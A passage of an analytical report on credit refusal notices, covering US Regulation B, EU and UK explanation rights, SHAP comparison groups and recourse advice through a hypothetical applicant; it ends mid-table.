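The amended regulation states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the law behind Regulation B, does not provide for this test. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the CFPB bases its case mainly on the Act's wording. The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the agency reads that phrase as referring to a lender's reasons, not the effects of its decisions. It thinks earlier regulators relied too heavily on statements by members of Congress. It also worries that disparate-impact liability may push lenders to balance outcomes by race, which could violate the constitutional right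 to equal protection.

Critics reply that regulators and courts had accepted disparate-impact claims for about 50 years, and that Congress amended the Act several times without ruling them out. NCLC also points to the Senate report on the Act, which refers to a 1971 Supreme Court decision that recognised disparate impact in employment. The Court accepted it in housing too in 2015, but that decision doesn't settle the matter. The Court said such claims are available when a law's text refers to the consequences of actions, and the two sides disagree about whether the Act's phrase "on the basis of" does so. Since a 2024 ruling, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a law, so they could reject either the CFPB's new interpretation or the old one.

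Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell, and 21 state attorneys general signed a joint letter against the changes to the disparate-impact and related rules. In May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington, DC, and asked the court to strike down the amendments as contrary to the Act. The Alliance also alleged that the agency had analysed the costs inadequately, allowed only 32 days for comments and acted under a director without proper authority. It did not seek temporary relief, so filing the suit did not delay the changes.

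Lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race or another protected characteristic. They also may not design or apply a neutral-looking feature as a proxy to intentionally help or hurt a protected group. A lender that deducted points for certain postcodes to avoid Black applicants would still break federal law, but one that did so purely to reduce defaults would probably not violate the amended regulation, even if the effect on Black applicants was the same.

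The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other housing-related credit, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on them. States including New York and Illinois have fair-lending laws that allow such claims for other kinds of credit, and New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its amendments. Private plaintiffs can also ask a court to recognise disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself.

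The change matters most to Maria if her lender wants to deduct points for her county's unemployment. Doing so for a credit card now carries less legal risk under federal law, though a state law may still prevent it. The law has probably changed less for a lender that wants to help hard-hit places. According to Greenberg Traurig, the CFPB said special credit programmes may still target particular areas or income levels, provided they do not directly use protected characteristics to decide who qualifies.

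### Individual assessment or the same rule for everyone?

The Finnish tribunal wanted lenders to assess applicants as individuals. This seems right for place of residence, because an applicant has little control over the local economy and may have a secure job in a struggling town. It is harder to apply as a general principle, because even a score based on someone's own missed payments estimates their risk from how other people with missed payments behaved. Still, a missed payment is part of the applicant's own record, and they can dispute or explain it.

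The argument for treating borrowers uniformly is that exceptions depend on who asks and who decides. Card issuers already make some exceptions. The Federal Reserve found that they sometimes contacted customers to learn why a payment had gone wrong, and that account managers could override an automatic cut to a credit limit. A customer who writes well or reaches a sympathetic manager may keep a limit that another customer in the same position loses. Discretion can also allow the prejudice that anti-discrimination law is meant to prevent, and it leaves less of a record than a formula does.

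These arguments support treating place and personal setbacks differently. A deduction for a hard-hit area is cheap and uniform, but it penalises people for their neighbours' troubles. A discount for a layoff depends on the applicant's own history. A lender could apply it uniformly by publishing a list of qualifying events and accepting the same documents from everyone, and could limit costs by requesting documents only from applicants whom the discount would lift above the cut-off. This would work best for people who left a large employer with a formal notice. Someone who lost casual work, or cut their hours to look after a parent, might have had an equally severe setback but have no documents to prove it.

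## What does the law require a refusal to explain?

Maria's lender has to explain its refusal even if it has good reasons to leave her town and her layoff out of the score. US law requires it to name the main factors that counted against her. In the European Union, she could also ask how the lender used her data, and reply. Neither requires a lender to mention circumstances it never considered.

### Specific reasons in the United States

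Under section 1002.9 of Regulation B, a US lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the outcome. If it refuses, its written notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within the next 60 days. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), a manual for the agency's examiners, still included this duty in July, so the April changes to the discrimination rules did not remove it.

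A lender can't meet its duty to explain a refusal by telling applicants that they fell short of its qualifying score or internal standards. The Federal Reserve's version of the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* in the eCFR, lists both explanations as insufficient.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation, limits the reasons given for a scored refusal to factors the lender scored. It also requires the lender to disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The CFPB gives the age of a car as an example.

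A lender that never scored the local economy therefore can't give it as a reason for a refusal, even out of kindness. That reason could hurt Maria, who might wait for the town to recover when she would have done better to pay down her credit card. If her lender did deduct points for county unemployment, and the deduction was one of the main reasons for the refusal, the lender has to tell her.

A model that uses postcodes is a harder case. Suppose it deducts points for Maria's postcode, and the analysts believe that people there default more because of the closure. The notice should say that she lost points for where she lives, because that is the factor the model scored. The closure is the analysts' theory about why postcode predicts default, and they could be wrong.

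Personal circumstances can become reasons for a refusal if a loan officer considers them. Some lenders score every application and send the borderline ones to an officer. If the officer then refuses, the CFPB requires the lender to give reasons from both the score and the officer's review. An officer who read about Maria's layoff and refused her because her new job was temporary would have to include the temporary job among the reasons. If the lender had refused her on the score alone, the reasons would come only from the score.

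Maria may receive a second list. When a lender uses a score based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries. This list does not replace the lender's own reasons. If the lender deducts points from a credit bureau's score for county unemployment, the deduction can appear only among the lender's reasons.

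### When a local factor appears on the notice

Under the version of the formula with the larger unemployment penalty, Maria loses 25 points for her county's unemployment and scores 421. Suppose again that applicants who just passed average 508 and live in places with average unemployment. Maria falls 28 points below them for her missed payment, 25 for county unemployment, 20 for card use and 14 for her short time in the job. County unemployment is the second-largest of these gaps, so it should be on her notice.

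However, the CFPB accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with all applicants. Suppose most of this lender's applicants live in struggling counties, and the average applicant loses 20 points for unemployment. Maria then loses only 5 points more than average. If she falls further below average on three other factors, a notice with three reasons will omit unemployment, although she still lost 25 points for it. A local penalty can therefore be left out of the notices because it affects so many applicants.

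Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The regulation also sets no threshold for how much a factor must matter to be "principal". A lender that wanted to be open about a local penalty could list it as a fourth reason.

The rules are less useful to someone whose circumstances the lender has counted in her favour. With the layoff discount, Maria gets 70 points for her payment history instead of 20, and her score is 496. If the averages of those who narrowly passed stay the same, she now does better than they do on payment history, 70 points against 48, so the missed payment drops off her notice. The notice lists only her card use and her time in the job. She would not learn from it that the lender had given her 50 points because of the layoff, and she might well complain that nobody had looked at her situation.

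### The withdrawn circular on checklists

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list stock reasons for lenders to tick. No box on the standard form covers the local economy.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), first released in September 2023, the CFPB said that lenders using AI or other complex models could not rely on the checklist if its reasons did not accurately describe why they had refused someone. They would have to change the form or write the real reason under "other".

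Its examples resemble cases from earlier sections of this report. A lender whose algorithm refused someone because of their profession would probably break the law if it ticked "income insufficient", even if it believed that the profession predicted income. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably need to give details such as the type of shop or its location, since "purchasing history" would be too vague. By that standard, the letter American Express sent Kevin Johnson in 2008 looks inadequate, because it did not identify the shops.

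The CFPB withdrew Circular 2023-03 on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and still lists it under *Withdrawn Guidance*. On the same day it withdrew Circular 2022-03, in which it had told lenders that using complex algorithms did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency made no particular objection to either circular. It wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its enforcement anyway. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but by July 2026 it had archived the page for Circular 2023-03.

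This had a limited effect on the law, because the circular imposed no legal requirements of its own and its main point rests on an official comment about the sample forms. Under that comment, a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on the list if it used a different factor. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, still carried the comment in August 2026.

The withdrawal has more effect on how specific a reason must be. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, but the CFPB no longer offers the examples from which a lender could have learned not to write "local factors" when it means "unemployment rate in your county". The agency also said it would give low priority to pursuing companies that depart from withdrawn guidance. Applicants can still sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for actual losses and, in an individual case, punitive damages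 of up to $10,000. A lender can avoid liability for a defective notice if the fault was a clerical or technical error that it corrects promptly.

### Meaningful information in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. They have to ask for this information, whereas a US lender must give its reasons without being asked.

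In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* explains that, under this ruling, producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In that case, the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was low. A bureau whose scores are used this way therefore can't avoid the right by replying that it only supplies scores and the bank makes the decisions.

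In February 2025 the court considered what the information has to contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, so the refusal was hard to understand.

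According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on case C-203/22, a company that automates a credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not make sense of it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation.

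The Dun & Bradstreet case also involved trade secrets. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law may not set a general rule that denies people access to trade secrets.

In the EU, Maria could ask about the layoff discount even though it had helped her, because the lender had used information about her layoff to calculate her score. She could also ask about an unemployment penalty based on her address. But if the lender had never considered the closure, she could not use this right to find out what it had to do with her score, and an honest answer would describe the three features in the formula.

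A counterfactual alone could hide the penalty. Under the original formula, Maria would have passed with card use of 26%. With the 25-point penalty, she would need to bring it down to 1%. The statement "we would have approved you if you had used 1% of your limit" is true, but it doesn't reveal that her county made the target much harder to reach. If the lender instead told her that she would still have been refused in a county with average unemployment, with 446 points, she could easily conclude that her county hadn't mattered. The court more broadly requires the company to explain which data it used and how, which should prevent this.

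In the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU (2023) quoted part of the GDPR's preamble, under which companies should consider "the specific circumstances and context in which the personal data are processed". The passage then covers sound statistics, accurate data and the risk of discrimination. It should not be read as creating a duty to consider hardship, because a lender can satisfy all of it without asking why someone missed a payment.

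### A right to reply

The GDPR generally lets people state their view on a decision made solely by automated means, contest it and have a person review it. Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), a new EU law on consumer credit, extends similar rights to any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. These rights therefore also apply when a loan officer looks at a score before deciding.

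The applicant can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. They can then give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application after an automated assessment must tell the applicant about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. Where relevant, it must also direct them to debt advice.

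Article 18 also requires the assessment itself to consider income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and the lender may not rely only on credit history. Maria's formula includes neither income nor expenses, so an EU lender could not use it on its own. Because the article refers to the consumer's circumstances, it seems to cover Maria's new wages more clearly than her county's unemployment rate.

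Illness is harder to take into account than a layoff because the directive bars lenders from basing the assessment on special categories of data, which include health. An applicant who missed payments during cancer treatment has a right to state their view, but the reviewer apparently may not use the diagnosis to assess whether they can repay. The applicant could instead show that their income fell for six months and has since recovered, which protects their privacy and may be all the reviewer needs. This works less well for someone whose income is still low and who wants to explain that their treatment is nearly over.

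A review also does not entitle anyone to a loan. The lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. It could not approve Maria out of sympathy alone for her layoff, but it might approve her on the strength of her new payslips. The directive's preamble (Council of the European Union, 2023) is more explicit about individual circumstances when an existing borrower falls behind. Lenders should then consider those circumstances when deciding whether to ease the terms, for example by pausing payments.

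The European Union gave member states until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary national laws, which were to apply from 20 November 2026. France issued its ordinance in September 2025. Germany passed its law in April 2026, after the deadline but before the laws were to apply. Applicants generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private lender, so in a country without a national law in place, someone like Maria would have to rely on the GDPR, which needs no such law.

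### The AI Act and the United Kingdom

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation. It applies when a decision is based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

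This right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it will probably add little for ordinary consumer loans. It could matter more when a loan officer uses a score to help decide on a mortgage, which the consumer credit directive does not cover. A simple table of points may also fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article 86 would apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those used in credit. The delay would cover the chapter that defines and regulates these systems, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. A lender could argue that the right has no effect until the definition applies, though an applicant could reply that the Commission did not propose to change the date of Article 86.

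The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the US list of principal reasons. Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that refuses someone because of information from a credit reference agency generally has to tell them this and identify the agency. The UK's version of the GDPR keeps the right to meaningful information about automated decisions. Under the related safeguards, as rewritten by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a lender that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Austrian judgment does not bind UK courts because it came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

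### Required, permitted or ruled out

The table shows how these rules apply to the ways a lender might bring context into Maria's refusal. The EU column assumes that the lender used automated scoring and that national law implements Article 18.

| Explanation | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A local penalty that was a principal reason | Required | Required if she asks |
| A layoff discount that was too small to change the outcome | Permitted | Required if she asks |
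| Local hardship as a reason, when the lender never considered it | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Separate background information about the local economy | Probably permitted | Probably permitted |
| What would have changed the decision | Permitted | Sometimes needed |
| An invitation to contest the decision and get a human review | Permitted | Required |

Lenders in Germany may no longer use address data in scores, so the case in the first row should not arise there. The last row covers only what the refusal must contain. Regulation B separately requires US lenders to consider some information that applicants present about their credit history.

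A lender can probably add true background information lawfully, because these rules govern only what it gives as its reasons. It would have to keep the background separate from the reasons. For example, it could write, "Unemployment in your county is 9%. We did not use this in our decision." The first sentence alone would be misleading under the heading "reasons for our decision".

Comparing Maria with people from her own town who just passed is riskier in the US. The CFPB allows other methods of choosing reasons only if their results are substantially similar to those of the two methods it describes. In the earlier example, the local comparison shrank the shortfall for Maria's short time in the job from 14 points to 2. In a formula with more factors, that change could replace her time in the job with a less important factor on the notice. The lender would be safer choosing the reasons by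 one of the CFPB's two methods and adding below them that many successful applicants from her town had also started new jobs recently.

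## How can the reasons for a score be put in context?

US law leaves a lender some freedom in how it picks the main reasons for a refusal, and the choice of comparison group can change those reasons. Maria's score is 446 whichever group her lender uses, but the main reason is her missed payment when she is compared with approved applicants across the country, and her card balance when she is compared with those in her own county.

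### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP builds on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint profit among people who worked together. Each person gets the average amount by which the profit rises when they join, taken over every order in which the team could have assembled. In credit, the features take the place of the workers, and the gap between the applicant's score and the comparison group's average takes the place of the profit. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

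φᵢ = Σ w(S) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(S) = |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

- i is the feature in question, such as the time since the last missed payment, and φᵢ is its share of the gap.
- n is the number of features, which is 3 in Maria's case.
- S is any set of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in it. The sign Σ means adding up over all such sets.
- v(S) is the score of a mixed applicant, who has Maria's values for the features in S and the comparison group's values for the rest.
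- v(S ∪ {i}) is the score once feature i has switched to Maria's value too.
- The exclamation mark means multiplying all whole numbers up to that one, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! counts as 1.
- w(S) is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S switch before i does.

Suppose approved applicants nationwide average 50 months since their last missed payment (counting anyone above 60 months as 60), 30% card utilisation and 48 months in their job. Under Maria's original formula, their average score is 500 + 100 − 30 + 48 = 618. The table shows the calculation of the missed payment's share.

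| Features already switched to Maria's values | Weight w(S) | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 618 | 538 | −80 |
| Card utilisation | 1/6 | 568 | 488 | −80 |
| Time in job | 1/6 | 576 | 496 | −80 |
| Both | 1/3 | 526 | 446 | −80 |

The change is the same in every row because the formula only adds and subtracts. For any such linear formula, the whole calculation shrinks to one step:

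Share of a feature = its weight in the formula × (applicant's value − comparison group's average)

For the missed payment, that is 2 × (10 − 50) = −80. This shortcut doesn't work for a model with interactions, because the effect of switching one feature depends on which others have already been switched. With 79 features, an exact calculation would have to consider about 6 × 10²³ sets, although Chen and colleagues describe much faster exact methods for tree models.

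### A feature the model never used

The shortcut holds even if the features are correlated, as long as the values for features not yet switched come from the whole comparison group. Chen and colleagues call the results marginal Shapley values. Conditional Shapley values instead use values typical of people who share the features already switched. The two versions agree for a linear formula with independent features, but otherwise they can differ a lot. In one study Chen and colleagues cite, the conditional version gave high importance to body mass index in a mortality model that did not use it, because the index was correlated with features the model did use.

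This could easily happen with local conditions. Suppose someone adds county unemployment to the features being explained, though Maria's formula has no term for it. Approved applicants average 48 months in their job nationwide and 16 in counties like Maria's. Maria has 6, so she is 42 points below the national average. If county unemployment comes first in the order, it lowers the expected job points from 48 to 16, a change of 32, and Maria's own time in the job accounts for the remaining 10. If her time in the job comes first, it accounts for all 42 and unemployment adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives unemployment 16 points and time in the job 26.

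The 16 points reflect the fact that short job tenure is common in places like Maria's. But she would not gain any points by moving to another county with her record unchanged. A US lender's reasons must relate to factors it scored, so county unemployment could not be one of them, and a lender that wants to explain its formula should use the marginal version.

### Country or county?

Suppose approved applicants in Maria's county average 20 months since a missed payment, 35% utilisation and 16 months in their job. Many went through the same closure, so recent missed payments and new jobs are common among them. The table shows how far Maria falls short of this group and of three others. The applicants who just passed are the ones from the first example, and an applicant with the maximum score has no missed payment for 60 months, an unused card and 60 months in a job.

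| Comparison | Score | Missed payment | Card utilisation | Time in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just passed, nationwide | 508 | 28 | 20 | 14 |
| All approved, nationwide | 618 | 80 | 50 | 42 |
| All approved, Maria's county | 521 | 20 | 45 | 10 |
| Maximum score | 680 | 100 | 80 | 54 |

Each row correctly accounts for the gap between Maria's 446 points and the score in the second column. The missed payment comes first in three rows, and card utilisation comes first in the county row.

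Lenders differ in what they compare an applicant with. Many SHAP tools default to a random sample of the model's development data, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide from the US research organisation FinRegLab. Many lenders override this and use approved applicants, while some use everyone who applied. Others use the maximum score, which has the advantage of keeping the reasons the same when a lender changes its cut-off because of the economy. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe comparing applicants with values at or near the maximum as common practice, but suggest that something like the median may be more reasonable. They also consider the nearest point at which the applicant would have passed. This is best for the applicant, but it differs from person to person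 and so may be hard to explain to many customers.

Comparing applicants with a baseline of zeros works badly. Someone with zero months since a missed payment, zero card utilisation and zero months in a job would score 500 and pass. Compared with that person, Maria's missed payment counts 20 points in her favour because it was 10 months ago. Using averages instead avoids this problem in a linear formula, but not always in other models. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) found that, on German credit data, using zeros or averages usually gave results that conflicted with those of the other methods it tried.

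Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off. A refusal notice is supposed to explain why an applicant was refused instead of approved and show them where they fell short. A comparison with someone far above the cut-off does this less well, which counts against using the maximum score as the reference and, to a lesser extent, against using all approved applicants nationwide. The argument does not settle whether the reference group should be local. The county group's average score of 521 is much closer to the cut-off than the national group's 618, but applicants who just passed nationwide are closer still, and the missed payment is again the first reason when they are the reference.

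A lender could compare Maria only with people in her county who narrowly passed, but there may be very few of them. In a group of 12, replacing one person who missed a payment 2 months ago with one who has not missed any for 60 months raises the average time since a missed payment by almost 5 months. That adds nearly 10 points to Maria's shortfall, although nothing about her or her county has changed.

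### Similar records instead of similar places

Sudjianto and Burakov give the best available evidence on how often the choice of comparison group changes the leading reason for a refusal, but their groups differ by credit record, not by place. In each of five simulated data sets, they explained 400 refusals by comparing the applicants first with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, and then with the narrow passers whose records the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. The leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. The most common change, for 11%, was from delinquency to card use and other revolving credit, while 5% had the opposite change.

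By contrast, replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation changed the leading reason for only about 7%. So in this simulation, changing the comparison group affected the leading reason more than the model's errors did. The applicant with 53% utilisation, described earlier, was chosen as the most extreme case of its kind.

Sudjianto and Burakov also analysed 9,443 real records of home-equity credit lines from the scoring company FICO. They did not compare different groups in these records, so it is unknown how often the leading reason would change in real data. Neither data set included local conditions. In the real data, only 45 to 76 of the roughly 940 people in each test had narrowly passed, which shows how quickly a comparison group can shrink.

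The main subject of their paper is a different way of putting a feature in context, called conditional weight of evidence. The traditional weight of evidence measures how common a value, such as 85% utilisation, is among people who defaulted compared with people who did not. The conditional version measures how much the value changes someone's estimated risk once the lender knows the rest of their record:

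Conditional weight of evidence = log odds of default given the full record − log odds of default given the record without this feature

In one example, people whose records match the applicant's apart from revolving credit have a 10% risk of default. Taking the applicant's revolving credit into account raises the estimate to 20%. The odds rise from 10:90 to 20:80, a factor of 2.25, and the natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81. A negative logarithm would mean the information lowered the estimated risk.

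How much a reason counts can depend heavily on the rest of a person's record. In the simulation, using less than 20% of one's available credit had a traditional weight of −1.71, which is strongly reassuring. Among people with long credit histories, the conditional weight averaged only −0.49, because a lender that already knows about someone's missed payments and credit inquiries learns less from their low credit use.

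If a lender added county unemployment to the record, it could use this method to measure how much information a missed payment gives about default by someone in a hard-hit county. This is close to asking whether Maria deserves a layoff discount, though county unemployment would not show who had been laid off. Nobody seems to have tried this. The result would help in designing a model, but it would not be a reason for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that conditional weight of evidence measures information about default, whereas a reason has to explain why the applicant's score fell short of a passing score.

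### What makes a reason faithful?

There are many ways to test whether an explanation is faithful, and they can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues examined eight criteria, which they sort into three families:

- Changing features should change the score by about as much as their attributions predict.
- Changing the features named as reasons should move the score.
- Keeping only the named features should preserve the result, or changing all the others should barely affect it.

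Suppose a lender deducts 30 points from anyone who lives in a county with high unemployment *or* has been in their job for less than a year. Both apply to Maria. The lender gives "high unemployment in your county" as a reason. If it changes her county to one with low unemployment, she still loses the 30 points because of her new job, so the reason fails a test from the second family. If it takes an approved applicant to whom neither condition applies and changes only their county to Maria's, that person loses 30 points, so the reason passes a test from the third. SHAP would attribute 15 points of Maria's deduction to each factor.

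Shanklin and colleagues think such conflicts arise because calling an explanation "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims. The notice is false if it means that Maria would have scored higher in a better-off county, but true if it means that her county was enough to lower her score by 30 points. I find this persuasive, and it implies that a lender giving contextual explanations should test the claim an applicant will probably take from the sentence as well as the number behind it.

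### Three ways to add context

Shanklin and colleagues do not discuss local conditions, but their approach can be applied to the main ways of adding them. The first row below uses the formula that deducts 25 points for unemployment in Maria's county, and the other two use the original formula.

| Context | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A local feature that the model used | "High unemployment in your county lowered your score." | Swap in the national unemployment rate. Her score should rise. |
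| A comparison with local peers | "Compared with approved applicants in your county, you fell furthest behind on card use." | Swap in the peers' average for each feature in turn. Card use should raise her score most. |
| Background that the model did not use | "Unemployment in your county is 9%. Our score does not include it." | Check the figure, then swap in another rate. Her score should stay the same. |

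All three sentences pass, but each could still leave Maria with a false belief.

Using the national rate instead of the local one raises Maria's score from 421 to 446, so the sentence is true. But she would still be refused, and she might wrongly conclude that she would have got the loan if she lived elsewhere. The lender could prevent this by adding that her score would have been too low in any county.

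An applicant whose notice lists only "unemployment rate in your county" cannot tell whether the rate counted for or against her. If she has just lived through a factory closure, she may well assume that the lender made an allowance for it. According to FinRegLab, some lenders already give the direction of a factor, such as "too few credit lines". The online lender Upstart says in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* that it developed a method for adding this information.

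Upstart also combines the SHAP values of similar features into groups before ranking them, which is common when a model has hundreds of features. Grouping could easily hide a local penalty. Suppose Maria is compared with all approved applicants nationwide, and we assume they live in places with average unemployment. She loses 80 points for the missed payment, 50 for card use, 42 for her time in the job and 25 for county unemployment. If the lender puts the last two into a group called "employment", the group has 67 points and ranks above card use. Maria would read "employment" as referring to her own job, although more than a third of those points come from the county's unemployment rate. FinRegLab advises particular care when a lender combines substantially different features or data from different sources.

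The comparison with approved applicants in Maria's county is accurate as long as the notice names the group. Shortening it to "your main problem was card use" would make a broader claim, which the other three comparisons contradict. Reducing her card use to the local average would raise her score by 45 points to 491, still too low for approval, but Maria might think it would be enough.

The lender compares her with her neighbours only after it has made its decision, but she might also think that the comparison affected the decision. Two people with identical records in different counties would get the same score but could get different main reasons. FinRegLab reports that some lenders check whether similar applicants receive the same reasons for similar refusals. A lender that used local groups would have to change that check or expect it to flag these differences.

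A more serious problem is that comparing Maria with local peers can completely hide a local penalty. Everyone in her county has the same county unemployment rate, so if the lender deducts 25 points for it, they all lose the same amount. SHAP will then give the unemployment rate no share, however large the deduction, and the explanation will omit the one reason that was about her location.

To find such a penalty, a lender or regulator has to compare Maria with people elsewhere. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses a similar approach to look for discrimination in hiring. It replaces the features that stand in for a protected characteristic with values from the advantaged group and checks whether the decision changes. In Maria's case, the lender or regulator would replace her county's unemployment rate with that of a prosperous county.

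If the peer group is too small, an explanation can also reveal who its members are. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (2026) explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with a single accepted applicant and accounting exactly for the difference in their scores. This avoids averages that describe no actual person. But if the accepted applicant lived in Maria's town and the explanation included their card use and time in the job, Maria might be able to work out who they were.

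If a refusal letter includes background information about Maria's county, the words "our score does not include it" should make her less likely to think that someone considered the county's troubles in the decision. But a person or language model writing the letter may join the background to the refusal with "because" to make the text flow, which would present the background as a reason.

The disclaimer also has to be precise. A lender using the original formula can truthfully say "Our score does not include local unemployment", but it would probably be false to say "The local economy did not affect your score". The formula counts Maria's missed payment, which the closure may have led to, and her having been in her job for only 6 months, which is likely due to the closure. If she reads the first statement as the second, she may think her lender is denying something she knows to be true.

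With the original formula, a lender might choose the reasons without using the local comparison, then add the comparison below them: "Many approved applicants in your county also started new jobs recently or missed a payment in the past two years. They used 35% of their card limits on average, and you used 80%. We applied the same pass mark to everyone." She would then know what is unusual about her record and what is ordinary where she lives. She would still need to know that using 35% of her limits would not have been enough.

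## Can advice on what to change fit the applicant's circumstances?

The comparison with her county shows Maria that her card use is unusually high, but not how she could get the loan. For that she needs recourse, a set of actions that would lead to approval. She is 54 points short, and each of these plans would bring her to exactly 500, provided she pays on time and keeps her job.

| Plan | Card debt to repay | Time needed |
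|---|---|---|
| Cut card use from 80% to 26% | $2,700 | None, if she has the money |
| Wait and cut card use to 44% | $1,800 | 6 months |
| Only wait | $0 | 18 months |

The best plan depends on how much money she can spare and how soon she needs the loan. Her lender's formula contains neither.

### The least costly change

Researchers usually treat recourse as an optimisation problem:

Find the action a with the lowest cost(a), such that score(x + a) ≥ cut-off and a belongs to A

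Here x stands for the applicant's current features, x + a for the features after the action, and A for all the actions open to them. In Maria's case, d is the number of percentage points by which she cuts her card use, and t is the number of months she waits. Each month adds 3 points, so she needs d + 3t ≥ 54.

The idea grew out of the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, set out the original formula, which minimises the sum of a penalty for missing the desired decision and the distance between the old and new features. To put dollars, months and percentages on one scale, Wachter and colleagues divided each change by how much the feature typically varies between people. If card use typically varies by 20 percentage points and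 time in a job by 12 months, a 20-point cut counts as much as 12 more months at work.

Ustun and colleagues (2019) limited the search to changes a person can make, which gives the form above. For linear models such as Maria's, their method can also show that someone has no recourse. Karimi and colleagues (2020) objected that features do not change one at a time. They replaced the list of changes with actions and used a causal model to work out how each action affects other features.

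### How Maria's limits enter the calculation

Nobody can get younger or undo a past default, so the method has to hold such features fixed for every applicant. The county unemployment rate is nearly as fixed for Maria, since she could get a different rate only by moving.

Other limits are specific to the applicant. If she can repay at most $1,800 and needs the loan within six months, only the middle plan is left. If she could repay only $1,000, she would have 484 points after six months, and no plan would work.

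Within those limits, the cost function has to reflect how hard she finds each change. Waiting a month earns her as many points as repaying three percentage points of her card limit, or $150. She should wait the full 18 months if waiting a month bothers her less than finding $150, and repay the $2,700 if it bothers her more. The middle plan makes sense if she has $1,800 in savings and would have to take the other $900 out of her rent money.

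Causal links matter because one action can change several features. Suppose Maria chooses the middle plan and, after three months, takes a better-paid job to raise the money. When she reapplies, she will have been in her job for 3 months instead of 12, and her score will be 491.

Repaying debt also takes time, during which her score rises anyway. If she repays $150 a month, she gains 6 points a month and reaches 500 after nine months, having repaid $1,350. If her letter had told her only to get down to 26%, she might have kept repaying for 18 months before reapplying, by which time she would have qualified even if she had repaid nothing.

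### Fewer options, fewer workable plans

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, studied what happens when advice has to respect individual limits. Before seeing any advice, applicants mark the features they can't change, and can rank or score the rest by difficulty. The method turns these answers into weights and multiplies the effort assigned to each change by its weight. If the weights run from 1 to 7, four ranked features might get weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7. A steeper curve might give 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7, which mainly penalises the last choice.

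Budde and colleagues mainly used a synthetic data set, generated from an assumed causal model to imitate German credit records. Applicants could change up to four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The researchers compared two ways of finding plans for these changes, a slow search that used the true causal model and a neural network trained to produce plans quickly.

They also checked whether each plan was plausible, meaning that the applicant's new combination of features was at least as likely in the data as the old one. The search had to meet this condition, but the network's training only encouraged it.

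| Features each person could change | Successful plans, search | Successful plans, network | Plausible plans, network |
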